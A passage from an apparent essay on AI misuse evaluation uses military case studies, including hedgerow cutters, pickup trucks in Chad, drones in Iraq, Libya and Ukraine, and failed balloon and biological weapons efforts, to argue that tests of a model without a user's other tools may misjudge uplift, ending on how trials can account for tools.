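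Planners expected the US First Army to reach a line through the town of Saint-Lô by 20 June. It took another month. The planners had known about the hedgerows, but commanders were preoccupied with the landings and did little to prepare for the terrain. In a survey after the battle, not one officer in a hundred recalled knowing beforehand what it was like. The army overestimated what its tanks could do because it had overlooked the bottleneck the hedgerows created.

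The best way through a hedgerow was a tank with a bulldozer blade, but a tank battalion usually had only four of these, and the army needed hundreds more. Engineers could also use explosives, but one engineer calculated that a single tank company would need 17 tons to advance a mile and a half. The Germans could also tell from the explosions where a tank was about to appear.

Several units then invented metal cutters that let an ordinary tank push through by itself. Sergeant Curtis Culin invented the best-known one. Many of the soldiers present laughed when someone first suggested the idea, but General Omar Bradley, who commanded First Army, saw a demonstration on 14 July and ordered mass production. By 25 July, workshops had made more than 500 cutters, and about three in five of First Army's tanks soon had one. The metal was scrap, so the main cost was labour. According to *COBRA Preparations*,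 a chapter of the US Army's official history, Bradley arranged to fly in extra welding crews and equipment from England.

A tank that could cross a field still needed infantry to protect it, but tank crews and infantry could barely communicate. Only one of the seven radios in an infantry company worked with the tanks' radios, so soldiers improvised with field telephones and hand signals. Many infantry commanders had never worked with tanks, and some tank battalions had joined their divisions only weeks before the invasion. Divisions set up their own training and rehearsed behind the lines. The attacks Doubler describes suggest how much this preparation mattered.

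| Attack | Way through the hedgerows | Did tanks, infantry and engineers work together? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill 192, 12–16 June | No special method | Not yet trained to | Failed, with 1,253 casualties |
| Villiers-Fossard, 20 June | Explosives | No, they became separated | Withdrew after losing four tanks |
| Villiers-Fossard, 29–30 June | Explosives and 12 bulldozer tanks | Yes, until the last phase | Took the position, with 401 casualties |
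| South of Carentan, 4–5 July | Explosives | Trained to, but teamwork broke down | Advanced 1,600 yards, with 2,100 casualties |
| Hill 192, 11 July | Explosives and bulldozer tanks | Yes | Took the hill in a day |
| Operation Cobra, 26–27 July | Cutters on about three-quarters of one regiment's tanks | Yes | Advanced over six miles, losing three tanks and fewer than 200 men |

Success correlated more closely with teamwork than with any device. At Villiers-Fossard in late June, the attackers lost no tanks in the hedgerows while infantry protected the tanks, then lost 27 when they crossed an open airfield without support. The division that attacked south of Carentan had trained for the hedgerows but was new to combat. Under fire, an infantry commander threatened to shoot a tank officer, and a tank commander threatened to shoot infantrymen.

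These attacks don't isolate the effect of the cheap additions, because other factors could also have affected the results. In the second attack on Hill 192, the division's own artillery fired 20,000 rounds. Operation Cobra, the offensive that broke through the German line, opened with a huge air bombardment. By then the Germans had suffered almost 100,000 casualties in Normandy and replaced only 12 per cent of their losses. According to *COBRA*, the next chapter of the official history, American intelligence thought the Germans were capable only of defence.

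Culin's cutter also cannot be credited with the successes of 29 June and 11 July, because Bradley forbade its use until Cobra to keep it a surprise. Some units already had simpler attachments of their own, which makes the contribution of cutters in general harder to isolate.

Historians disagree about how much the cutters mattered. Doubler concludes that the new equipment and methods together were "perhaps not in themselves decisive", but that they let units advance with significantly fewer casualties. *COBRA Preparations* calls the bulldozer tank the most effective means of opening a gap, and values the cutter partly for raising morale, since tank crews feared the hedgerows more than they needed to. Carafano (2000), in *After D-Day*, counts the cutters among the myths about Cobra, along with air power and innovative tactics, and credits commanders' flexibility instead. Tank and AFV News'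 *Zaloga on the Culin hedgerow cutter* reports that the historian Steven Zaloga, who had included the story in an earlier book, now thinks the cutters' importance was probably exaggerated.

The production figures can't settle this disagreement. They cover only how many tanks had a cutter, so they don't show how many hedgerows the tanks cut or how many attacks would have failed without the cutters. The only recorded doubt about Culin's idea beforehand is the soldiers' laughter. The general who could act on the idea approved it as soon as he saw it work.

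### Pickup trucks in Chad, 1987

In 1987, Chad drove a Libyan army out of most of northern Chad in about eight months. Libya had more than 300 tanks and 60 aircraft. Chad had far less heavy equipment, but its soldiers moved quickly across the desert in ordinary pickup trucks, which gave the Toyota War its name. In the first major battle, at Fada on 2 January, Libya lost more than 90 tanks, and the usual figures for the dead are 784 Libyans and 18 Chadians.

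The trucks made the army faster and easier to supply. The University of Navarra's *Toyota wars and the next generation in counter insurgency strategies* puts fuel use at about 200 litres per 100 kilometres for a Libyan tank and 10 for a truck. At those rates, a hundred tanks would burn 100,000 litres crossing 500 kilometres of desert, and a hundred trucks would burn 5,000. A loaded truck in soft sand probably used more than that, but even at three times the rate it would have used far less than a tank. A truck could also carry up to 20 people.

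Chad had several advantages besides this simple change in logistics, which the article credits for its victory. France had aircraft and between 1,500 and 2,400 troops in the country, depending on the count, and the United States sent weapons. A Chadian faction that had fought alongside Libya switched sides in 1986. Chad won at Fada with faster vehicles, but it also had about 3,000 soldiers against roughly 1,500 Libyans and allied militia.

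The trucks gave no protection from aircraft. Chad captured the northern town of Aouzou on 8 August, but Libya retook it by the end of the month with air power and a much larger force. Chad then raided an air base inside Libya on 5 September and destroyed more than 20 aircraft. A ceasefire followed six days later.

The scale of the victory is uncertain. Most histories put Libyan deaths at 7,500, which the military history site OnWar considers extremely high for the forces involved. The usual figures for five of the main battles add up to between about 5,100 and 6,000 dead, so a total of 7,500 would require many more deaths in smaller actions. Some accounts also confuse the dead with other losses. For example, roughly 1,700 Libyans are said to have died at the base of Ouadi Doum, but Historia Scripta's *A Glimpse into the Past* lists 1,269 dead and 438 prisoners.

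Chad's victory looks like an upset because Libya had tanks and aircraft. Someone who expected Libya to win might have misjudged the trucks, the French, the change of allegiance or the Libyan army's willingness to fight. To show that experts underestimated the trucks, a historian would need an assessment from before January 1987 of what Chad's soldiers could do with them.

### Islamic State's commercial drones

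Experts had foreseen the danger of terrorist drones before Islamic State used them, and had at first overestimated it. Terrorist groups became interested in drones in the 1990s, but their plots mostly failed for about two decades. After the September 2001 attacks, press coverage emphasized how new and frightening these plots were, although the actual threat was small. Hezbollah and Hamas had more success with Iran's help, but Hezbollah's drone flights into Israel also achieved less than the alarm about them suggested.

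Islamic State had no state sponsor, but it bought small commercial drones, which by the mid-2010s were cheap, easy to fly and equipped with good cameras. In August 2014, it published aerial footage taken before it captured an air base in Syria. At that stage, commanders mainly used the drones to watch battles as they happened and to aim the group's existing artillery more accurately. The group also armed some of its drones, and in 2016 and 2017 it used these regularly in the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul. In October 2017, it released a video of a drone strike that destroyed a Syrian army munitions depot.

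In the car example's terms, a drone that helps artillery find its target complements the artillery. Commercial drones also substituted for a sponsor, since they gave the group some of what Hezbollah had needed from Iran.

Islamic State needed much more than the drones. A central committee ran the programme and standardised production, a purchasing network kept it supplied, and the group controlled territory where it could experiment with little interference. Other armed groups could buy similar drones, but few used them on a comparable scale. From 2018 they mostly copied what Islamic State had already done, and those with fewer resources lagged behind. One exception was the Houthi movement in Yemen, which used long-range drones.

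Islamic State's videos are poor evidence of how well its drones worked. The group made them to attract recruits and frighten its enemies, so it had good reason to publish its successes and leave out its failures. The videos show that some strikes succeeded, but calculating a success rate would also require counting the flights that achieved nothing.

### Small drones in Ukraine

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both armies have used more small drones than were used in any earlier war. Before that, an infantry soldier's main defences against a tank were guided missiles, which are accurate but expensive, and unguided rounds, which are cheaper but have a short range. Artillery could reach much further, but someone had to find the target first. Small drones can find targets, and some can also strike them.

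For the price of one Javelin, an American anti-tank missile, an army can buy more than 130 small attack drones, according to Erik Davis's *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (2025), published in the US Army War College's journal. If one drone in ten succeeds, the army gets 13 successful strikes for the same money instead of one. Even if every missile hit its target, the drones would be better value at any success rate above 1 in 130, or about 0.8 per cent.

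This comparison treats a drone hit as equal to a missile hit. If it took four drone hits to do the damage of one missile, the drones' advantage would fall from 13 times to about 3 times. The price also leaves out the operators and their training. But the gap is wide enough that the drones would probably still be cheaper after reasonable corrections.

Drone production has grown quickly. Davis puts Ukraine's capacity at four million drones a year and notes that one Ukrainian company makes more than 30,000 a month, compared with a total American output of 50,000 heavy artillery shells. By March 2026, another manufacturer, TAF Industries, reported making up to 100,000 drones a month.

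Estimates of what the drones have achieved vary widely:

| Date of source | Estimate | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Half of Russia's losses of one tank model, the T-90 | Davis, citing reports |
| March 2026 | 90 per cent of all confirmed Russian combat losses in 2025 | The founder of TAF Industries |

The two figures measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. The second comes from a man who sells drones and was replying to a rival's insult. It also covers only confirmed losses. Losses caused by drones are probably easier to confirm than those caused by artillery, because drones carry cameras, and this would raise the drones' share.

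Neither figure measures uplift. If artillery damages a tank and a drone then destroys it, a count of final causes attributes the whole loss to the drone, even though the two weapons are complements, like the model and the spanners. Drones may also have replaced other weapons. An army short of shells will use drones on targets that artillery would otherwise have hit, so the drones' share of losses can rise sharply while total losses rise much less. A fair baseline would be the losses the same army could have inflicted without drones, using its other weapons and perhaps more of them.

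The drones also depend on a large network of people and companies. In *Speed and Risk*, Schwennesen, Hardy and Remler (2026) draw on visits to Ukrainian workshops and front-line units to describe how volunteers, small companies and soldiers design, test and revise equipment together. *Speed and Risk* puts the average innovation cycle at six months. TAF's founder said that Ukrainian companies revise their products every week, while European competitors take three to five years to certify even minor upgrades. The six-month and weekly figures may refer to different things, since a company can change a product many times before the army adopts a substantially new design.

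Until new control software came into wide use in spring 2024, Russia disabled large numbers of Ukrainian drones by jamming their communications. The software cost little to copy, ran on commercial equipment that soldiers already had, and made the drones Ukraine had already bought useful again. It also gave units more technical work. Schwennesen and colleagues report that soldiers and technicians increasingly turn to online groups and AI language tools for help with this work, but they don't measure how much the AI adds.

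Russia has been slower than Ukraine to change its designs but can produce far more of a design once it works. Schwennesen and colleagues consider Ukraine's approach more effective. Their evidence comes largely from Ukrainian engineers and soldiers, and Schwennesen holds a medal from the Ukrainian parliament, so their comparison may be biased towards Ukraine.

### What experts had said about the drones

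Many powerful people have dismissed cheap drones, but most of the quotations come from well after the war in Ukraine began. Davis complains that several senior US Army leaders have played down the drones' effect despite three years of fighting. In March 2026, four years into the war, Armin Papperger described Ukraine's drone makers as "Ukrainian housewives with 3D printers in their kitchens". Papperger heads the German arms manufacturer Rheinmetall, which sells competing equipment. His remark may show that the arms industry was slow to accept the evidence, but it came too late to be a forecast that the war proved wrong.

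Davis credits Jack Watling, a British researcher on land warfare, with recognising the change earlier, during the fighting between Armenia and Azerbaijan that preceded Russia's full-scale invasion. Watling asked how an army could gather enough soldiers to take and hold a position when the other side had so many ways to find and strike them.

The clearest case of officials underestimating a cheap addition before the army adopted it comes from Russia. In 2023, a Russian developer saw that the army's drones needed a more secure radio link and designed one. He says the army's procurement officials derided it at first. According to Schwennesen and colleagues, it later performed well in the fighting in Russia's Kursk region. But the account of the officials' reaction comes from the man whose product they rejected, and nothing suggests that they tested the link, either alone or with a drone.

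Experts also overestimated some equipment. Ukrainian units told Schwennesen and colleagues that the Switchblade, an American attack drone, was "not up to the job". Several Western satellite-guided shells and rockets also did badly because they could not cope with jamming near the front. Like the Shermans in Normandy, these weapons met an obstacle in the field that limited what they could do.

### Does cheap precision in large numbers change war?

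For most of the twentieth century, an army could afford a few accurate weapons or many inaccurate ones. General James Rainey, who led the US Army's modernisation command, said, "My whole career I had to choose between mass and precision," but he thought soldiers would no longer face that choice. Davis calls weapons that are both accurate and cheap enough to use in large numbers "precision mass", and argues that they have changed how wars are fought.

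In 1980, the US Army's portable satellite navigation receiver cost about as much as a house. A receiver now costs 0.13 per cent of that, about the price of a toaster. Davis expects demand for electronics to keep growing as prices fall, by analogy with a pattern that the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed in the nineteenth century. When steam engines came to need less coal for the same work, Britain burned more coal, because people found many new uses for cheap power. This pattern resembles the access effect that Pilz and colleagues describe for AI.

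The next step concerns the value of numbers. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester modelled a battle in which each side's losses depend on how many opponents are firing at it. If A and B are the numbers on each side, and a and b are the rates at which one member of each side inflicts losses, then

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

The quantity aA² − bB² stays constant during such a battle, so a side's strength grows with the square of its numbers but only in proportion to the effectiveness of its members. If 100 soldiers fight 50 equally effective ones to the end, the larger side wins with about 87 survivors. Under this model, a force is therefore stronger when it stays together than when it splits up.

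Wayne Hughes, an American naval officer, argued that missiles follow a different rule, because they arrive in groups and the defender can stop some of them. In a simple version,

losses = (accurate shots − shots stopped) ÷ hits needed to disable one target

with losses at zero if the defender stops every shot. A football goalkeeper who can stop three shots a minute concedes no goals when three arrive and seven when ten arrive. The first three shots achieve nothing, and each one after that counts in full. A trial with a single shot would suggest that shooting was useless. Under this rule a weaker force can defeat a stronger one, and a concentrated force loses much of its advantage.

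Davis argues that cheap drones behave more like the missiles in Hughes's model than the gunfire in Lanchester's. An army still needs many soldiers in one place to take or hold ground, but gathering them makes them easier to find and strike. This changes how armies must organise themselves, whether or not drones help attackers more than defenders.

Davis claims more than the equations support. They show that large numbers of accurate weapons could inflict heavy losses on concentrated forces, but not how large the effect has been in Ukraine, because that depends on success rates and defences that outsiders can't measure well. They also leave out supply, training and morale, which did much to decide the attacks in Normandy. Sceptics see the drones as one more shift in the long-changing balance between attack and defence.

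Davis accepts part of this objection. He compares military innovation to the race in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the Red Queen has to run as fast as she can to stay in place. Both armies in Ukraine now have cheap drones, and each adapts to the other's improvements. An army that gave up its drones would probably suffer badly, so drones are highly valuable to each side, even though neither may have gained a lasting advantage.

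## Does the historical record show that separate tests understate danger?

The argument from battlefield history to AI testing rests on three claims: that cheap additions have sometimes multiplied what people could do with weapons they already had, that experts who looked at the weapon and the addition separately usually failed to see this coming, and that tests of AI models that leave out a user's other tools will fail in the same way. The historical record supports the first claim well and the second only weakly. It can't establish the third, but it does show which conditions the comparison depends on.

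A few well-documented cases, each with a baseline, are enough to show that separate tests have sometimes understated danger. Showing that they usually do is much harder. A historian would need predictions that experts made before each combination appeared, and would have to count those that were correct or too high as well as those that were too low. Extending the claim to AI also requires that people who misuse AI have whatever made the successful combinations work, such as training, supplies and the chance to practise.

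None of the successes in Normandy, Chad, Iraq and Ukraine has a clean baseline, but in Ukraine the effect is hard to dispute. Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026) describes a Ukrainian tank commander who keeps his tank hidden under netting. He saw tanks fight pitched battles early in the war, but now considers them all but impossible because small drones make moving armour so risky.

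### Improvised weapons that achieved little

Japan's balloon bombs combined ordinary bombs with paper balloons, which the wind carried across the Pacific in about 70 hours. Japan launched more than 9,000 of them between November 1944 and April 1945, according to Juillerat's *Balloon Bombs*. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Balloon Bombs* estimates that perhaps 1,000 reached North America, where people reported only about 285 incidents. Juillerat reports 361 balloons found, which may include later discoveries. The balloons killed six people in the continental United States, or about one for every 1,500 launched. All six were on a picnic in Oregon on 5 May 1945, after Japan had stopped the launches.

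Japan's balloon campaign failed despite years of preparation. Japanese military scientists first had the idea in 1933, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Japanese Balloon Bombs “Fu-Go”* (2016). The fact-checking site Snopes, citing a Smithsonian study, says that Japan spent two years on the balloons after American bombers raided Tokyo in 1942. Japan had industry and scientists, but it could learn very little from its thousands of attempts. Nobody could choose where a balloon came down, and Japan couldn't find out what the balloons had done. The American government persuaded the news media to keep quiet about them, partly to deny Japan that information. Japan concluded that the campaign had failed and gave up.

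Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, also tried to make biological weapons. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, describes a long and costly effort that failed despite impressive resources and dedicated staff. Bleek, in *Aum Shinrikyo’s biological weapons efforts*, calls it the most extensive programme of its kind yet discovered outside a government. He also concludes that repeated failures did not deter the cult, so it had persistence as well as money.

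One likely cause is that cult leaders tend to cultivate intense loyalty and discourage dissent, and people who are afraid to report a failure can't easily correct it. How much this mattered is uncertain, because outsiders had to reconstruct the programme afterwards. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) is one such reconstruction, and it took several years. The cult's nerve gas attack also shows that it could fail with one kind of weapon and cause deaths with another.

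Assessing the parts separately would have made both projects seem more dangerous than they were. Japan had working bombs and balloons that could cross an ocean, and Aum had money, trained people and the will to kill. Each project as a whole still lacked something essential, which a list of its parts would not have shown.

### What drones needed besides drones

Before the war in Ukraine, the political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli made a similar argument about drones in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016). They argued that advanced weapons spread slowly because designing and building them takes laboratories, test sites, factories and experience that a country can't easily borrow from other fields, and because using them takes a suitable organisation and a great deal of infrastructure. They examined three kinds of military drone and found that even the United States, Britain, Germany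 and France had struggled to produce or adopt them. They concluded that fears about the spread of drone warfare were significantly exaggerated.

They repeated the argument in *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (The Diplomat, 2016). They wrote that counting a country's drones without considering the support those drones need is like counting trains in the early twentieth century without considering the railway network. France spent about 15 years trying to develop its own long-range surveillance drones, then bought American ones.

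The article is especially useful because it made predictions. It said that drone wars between states were not viable in the near future, and gave Turkey as an example of a country failing to catch up. It also said that terrorists would get much better value from mortars and car bombs. Within a year, Islamic State was regularly using armed drones in Mosul. By 2019 Turkey was supplying armed drones to one side in Libya's civil war, and in 2020 Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli drones extensively against Armenia. The claim about value may still be right, since nobody has shown that Islamic State's drones achieved more for their cost than its other weapons.

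Yet Gilli and Gilli made these mistakes even though their whole argument was that drones depend on complements. They expected those complements to remain scarce, but Turkey acquired them and shared them with its allies. An evaluator who asks about a user's other tools can likewise misjudge how soon those tools will become available.

Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) then used the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh (which Azerbaijan and Armenia fought over) to test whether drones had revolutionised warfare. If so, they reasoned, drones should have got past air defences, helped weaker sides against stronger ones, and made close combat unnecessary. They found none of these effects. Drones worked well when skilled people used them alongside air defences, conventional weapons and electronic warfare, such as jamming an opponent's radar and communications. The other side shot down drones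 that lacked this support.

The war in Libya is the closest thing to an experiment. Between May and July 2019, Turkey gave the government in Tripoli 12 armed drones, and within a few months the government's opponents had destroyed nearly all of them. In November, Turkey sent air defences, electronic warfare equipment and trained staff. The government could then resume drone flights and strikes, and it won the battle for Tripoli despite losing 22 of its 24 drones by mid-2020.

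The drones achieved little alone and much more with support, which suggests a large positive interaction. But we have evidence for only three of the four cases in the car example, because nobody knows what the Turkish support would have achieved without drones. Some of the gain may have come from the air defences alone, since they also shot down the other side's drones.

Calcara and colleagues call drones a "significant force multiplier" in Nagorno-Karabakh when Azerbaijan combined them with its other forces. Armenia lost about a third of its tanks. But some analysts regard the battle for the city of Shusha as the most important, and there fog kept Azerbaijan from using drones against Armenian armour. Azerbaijani soldiers took the city in close fighting.

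Calcara and colleagues also criticise earlier sceptics for considering drones in isolation. Some had expected drones to fail in conventional wars, and the wars in Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh proved them wrong. Their mistake is the best evidence that separate assessments understate a weapon's danger. But enthusiasts also considered drones in isolation, and overestimated them by crediting them with victories that depended on air defences, artillery and infantry.

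### Replies from Ukraine

Calcara and colleagues studied drones weighing more than 600 kilograms and finished their analysis as Russia's full-scale invasion began. Most of the drones in Ukraine are far smaller and cheaper. In *Precise Mass in Action*, Plichta examines a third class, the one-way, long-range drones that Ukraine sends against military and industrial sites in Russia. He finds that they severely harmed Russia between June 2022 and January 2025, even though air defences could shoot them down. He objects that earlier research covered only a few types of drone and assumed that defenders could stop them easily.

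Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports, from a study by the British defence institute RUSI, that only about a tenth of Ukraine's strike drones reach their targets. A similar share of balloon bombs, one in nine, reached North America. The results were very different because a drone that gets through arrives at a place Ukraine has chosen, while a balloon could land anywhere on a continent. A low success rate alone is therefore a poor measure of danger.

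*Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), from the Washington research institute CNAS, takes a position between the two camps. It argues that drones have transformed the battlefield in Ukraine, but mostly perform jobs that more expensive weapons could already do. The change is in quantity. An army that can replace its cheap drones doesn't need them to survive, which answers part of the argument from air defence. CNAS still considers drones a supplement to artillery, not a substitute. A small drone more often disables a large vehicle than destroys it, and other weapons then finish it off. CNAS judges that drones have mattered most for gathering information.

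Opinion is still divided. An article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, argues that drones add new abilities in individual battles but don't change the outcome of wars. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Zagorodnyuk, 2026) argues that Ukraine is driving a change in military doctrine. Some of this disagreement is about what counts as a revolution. Drones could increase the losses from every attack without deciding who wins, and a test of danger would need to detect that increase even if a historian of strategy could ignore it.

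*The drone revolution?*, a review of the debate, argues that how much drones matter depends on the type of war, the political aims and the class of drone. It predicts that they will matter less in wars where both sides use many other technologies. Calcara and colleagues found that drones did better with more support. Both can be true, because adding more technology could raise or lower what a drone contributes. An army's electronic warfare equipment can complement its drones, while its artillery may already be able to destroy many of the same targets.

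Ukraine also supports part of what Gilli and Gilli wrote about industry and organisation, because a single drone is cheap but the ability to use millions of them was expensive. OSW (2025), a Polish research centre, reports that Ukraine made about 2.2 million drones in 2024. For 2025 the government set aside the equivalent of $18.5 billion to buy drones from Ukrainian firms, and later added about $5 billion. The industry lost money overall in the first year of the invasion, partly because it had no experience of large-scale production. The Irregular Warfare Center, an American defence organisation, notes that Ukrainian soldiers and volunteers had already spent eight years testing small drones against Russian-backed forces in the east.

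### How countermeasures erode an early advantage

An army that benefits from a new weapon also shows its opponent that the weapon works. The opponent can then copy it, counter it, or do both, and copying is quick when the parts are sold publicly. CNAS describes how Ukraine pioneered small, fast attack drones and Russia then used its own against Ukraine's offensive in the summer of 2023. Matthew Tattar of the US Naval War College argues that imitation and countermeasures remove most of the benefit of being first, according to a note in The Signal (2025) on his book *Innovation and Adaptation in War*.

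Copying a rival's weapon removes the rival's lead, but it doesn't make the weapon less harmful, and it may double the number of people using it. Of the two responses, only a countermeasure reduces the harm. This matters for AI misuse because most victims are not in a contest with the attacker. If two criminal groups acquire the same tool, neither gains an advantage over the other, but the public is worse off.

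A countermeasure can also be partial or temporary. Suppose a football team learns a new kind of shot and scores with seven out of ten. Goalkeepers then adapt and cut that to three in ten, which removes most of the advantage but leaves the shot worth taking. The team varies the shot and gets back to five in ten, so each success rate is accurate only for a while. RUSI's *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* describes both armies adapting in this way in 2024. The Ukrainian tank commander's experience suggests that after four years countermeasures had not made it safe for armour to move.

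A new tool can even leave its users worse off. Kuo (2021), in *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation*, argues that armed services with more commitments than resources sometimes gamble on a new capability and cut older ones to fund it, then discover that the new one can't do the work alone. Similarly, some scaffolds lowered AI models' scores by imposing a structure that didn't suit the models.

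### The cases side by side

In the table below, "delay" is the time from the first need, idea or trial to large-scale use. Turkey's support in Libya and Aum's programme were expensive, so they are evidence about combining resources but not about low prices.

| Case | What people already had | Addition | Earlier view | Delay | Effect | Limiting step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normandy, 1944 | Tanks | Hedgerow cutters | Soldiers laughed, a general approved on sight | Seven weeks after the landings | Faster movement, importance disputed | Teamwork with infantry |
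| Chad, 1987 | An army with few heavy weapons | Pickup trucks | Unclear | Unclear | Rapid victory, with foreign help | Protection from aircraft |
| Islamic State, 2014–17 | Artillery and fighters | Commercial drones | Mortars and car bombs are better value (2016) | About two years | Better-aimed artillery and regular strikes, success rate unknown | Supply, organisation and territory |
| Libya, 2019–20 | Armed drones | Air defences, electronic warfare and trained staff | Some sceptics expected drones to fail in conventional war | Four to six months | Drone strikes resumed | Enemy air defences |
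| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | Artillery, infantry and foreign support | Armed drones | Drone wars between states are not viable soon (2016) | Unclear | Armenia lost about a third of its tanks, from all causes | Weather, and infantry to take ground |
| Ukraine, from 2022 | Artillery and infantry | Small drones | Larger drones alone can't offset a stronger army (2022) | Eight years of trials | Armour can rarely move safely | Jamming, production and skilled operators |
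| Japan, 1944–45 | Bombs | Balloons | Unclear | 11 years | Six deaths | Aim and feedback |
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1990s | Money and trained staff | A biological programme | Some later accounts made such attacks sound easier than they are | Never succeeded | Programme failed | Probably organisation |

Additions clearly multiplied what people could do in some of these cases, although other causes make the size of the effect uncertain. The table's column of earlier views gives much less support to the claim that experts usually missed this effect. Only the rows for Islamic State, Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh contain expert views that proved too low or at least look doubtful, and two of those views come from the same article. None of the three came from a formal test of the separate parts, so the table has no example of the error that a stand-alone AI evaluation might make.

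There is also good reason to expect some assessments to overstate danger. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes several causes of excessive optimism in American weapons programmes. People underestimate how long projects take and look for evidence that confirms their hopes. The military services compete with one another, and programme managers may exaggerate to get money. An assessment may therefore overrate a new weapon even before anyone considers what else its users have. The direction of AI developers' bias is less obvious, since they benefit from presenting a model as both capable and safe.

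### Why successes can't give a rate

Even a much longer table wouldn't show how often improvised combinations succeed, because successes are more likely than failures to enter the record. Let s and f be the true numbers of successes and failures, and let a and b be the shares of each that someone records. Then

recorded success rate = sa ÷ (sa + fb)

This equals the true rate, s ÷ (s + f), only if a equals b, or if everything succeeds or everything fails.

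Suppose 100 car owners improvise a repair and 5 of the repairs hold. All 5 successful owners post a video, but only 5 of the other 95 do. Someone who watches all ten videos will see a success rate of 50 per cent, ten times the true rate. The viewer can't correct this error from the videos alone, because the same ten videos could come from a true rate of 50 per cent if every failed owner had posted, or 1 per cent if only 1 in 99 had. Watching a thousand such videos would make the estimate more precise but no less biased.

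CNAS faced this problem with footage from Ukraine, which, like Islamic State's videos, mostly leaves out the failures. CNAS therefore used the footage as evidence that an army had used a type of drone, not to judge how well the drone worked. Militarnyi's figure of about 10 per cent is more informative because it includes the drones that didn't arrive.

Failures can also be missing from the historical record for other reasons. Rosenau found it remarkable that Aum's failed biological programme had received "scant analytical attention" six years after the subway attack, despite a major American effort against such weapons. Without the subway attack, the programme might never have come to light. A group that tried something similar and quietly gave up would leave much less evidence. Bleek counts only two known attempts by people outside governments to make and spread biological weapons of the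 relevant kind, Aum's and the anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, and the count may omit an unknown number of abandoned efforts.

Expert predictions have the same problem. A general who dismissed an invention that later succeeded makes a better story than one who correctly dismissed a useless invention or an expert who correctly predicted a success. Another War Room article warns that a focus on revolutions encourages "a preoccupation with the new at the expense of the old". To estimate how often experts are wrong, a historian would need a list of assessments compiled before anyone knew the results, such as an army procurement office's assessments of every proposal it reviewed in a given year.

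Researchers can sometimes compare successes with failures. *The drone revolution?* cites a study by Anouk Rigterink of American drone strikes in Pakistan, which compared the six months after a strike hit its target with the six months after one missed. There were more terrorist attacks after the hits. Researchers could not have found this difference from a list of successful strikes alone.

### What armies had that small groups lack

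Nearly all the successes in the table came from organisations with far more people, money and time than a small group planning to misuse AI would have. The American divisions in Normandy could train behind the lines before they attacked again. Islamic State controlled territory where it could experiment. Ukraine had eight years of practice and a state budget, and it could lose most of its long-range drones and still benefit from the rest. An individual or small group might not get a second attempt.

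Armies in daily combat also find out quickly whether something works. Japan's balloon campaign lacked that feedback and achieved almost nothing, even though a state ran it and made thousands of attempts. A small group working in secret has similar trouble with physical tasks, because it can't openly ask experts what went wrong and, like many novices in the laboratory trial, may not notice that an early step has failed. In these respects, estimates based on military history will tend to overstate what a cheap tool adds for a small malicious group.

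For a user who does resemble an army, the comparison also suggests looking at whether they can supply what an AI model lacks, including skilled people. Turkey made Libya's failing drones useful in this way, and a government, or a group with a government's help, could do the same for a model.

### What software has that weapons lack

In other respects, the history of weapons may understate the danger from AI. Workshops had to make every hedgerow cutter, and Ukraine has to make every drone, but anyone with access to a useful program can copy it at almost no cost. Davis notes that DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese AI model, would fit on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Running the model takes far more equipment than storing it, but users can rent computers or pay someone else to run it.

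Improvements also come faster in AI. Japan took 11 years to go from an idea to its first mass launch. New frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was still running, and each could make people's existing tools more useful. How quickly armies adopt physical equipment would therefore be a poor guide to how quickly people adopt a new scaffold.

Gilli and Gilli argued that weapons spread slowly partly because a country can't easily borrow the necessary know-how from elsewhere. AI may also weaken this limit, because a model that gives reliable expert advice lets people borrow know-how. It doesn't give them factories, test sites or materials, so the argument remains stronger for physical weapons than for cyberattacks. Feedback is also easier to get on a computer than it was for Japan, which had to wait for news from another continent.

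Low copying costs help defenders as well. A developer can distribute a software fix almost as cheaply as an attacker can distribute a tool, although each organisation still has to install it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can also monitor its use, add safeguards or withdraw it. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer has no more control over it than an army has over a captured weapon. How quickly a combination becomes less useful to attackers will therefore depend on how the developer released the model and how well potential victims maintain their systems.

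AI should also be easier to study than war, because evaluators can test people with the model, the tool, both or neither. Nobody can rerun the Libyan campaign with Turkey's air defences but without the drones, so researchers have to infer what would have happened from whichever attempts were recorded.

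## How can an evaluation account for tools without testing every combination?

A full trial of a model and one tool needs four groups of people: one with both, one with neither, and one with each alone. Ten tools can form 1,024 sets, so testing every set with and without the model would take 2,048 groups. Nobody can run a trial that large, and most of the sets would be useless to an attacker. Evaluators therefore have to choose a few sets to test and allow for the rest.

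### Declaring a set of tools

The easiest option is to give everyone in the trial the same specified set of tools, whether or not they have the model. The trial then measures the model's uplift for people who already have those tools, and the tools' own effect can't inflate the result. Vaccaro and colleagues also want evaluators to state in advance anything else likely to change the result. Their list includes the scaffold, the computing power available for each answer, any retraining for the task, participants' experience with the model, and their chance to use it repeatedly and learn from it.

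Writing the list takes almost no effort, but participants also need time to learn the tools, as the trials with doctors suggest. The bigger weakness is that the result holds only for the tools on that list. Evaluators who leave the spanners out of the car example will measure an uplift of 0.12 instead of 0.48, and they won't be able to detect the mistake from their data.

A published list of tools at least lets other people notice what is missing. *Declare and Justify* (2024), by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that developers should state and justify all the assumptions behind an evaluation. Surveys of what people use can help evaluators choose which tools to list. AISI has analysed 177,000 tools for AI agents to learn what tasks the agents perform, although such a survey mostly reflects legitimate users.

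### Why the two-by-two trial is expensive

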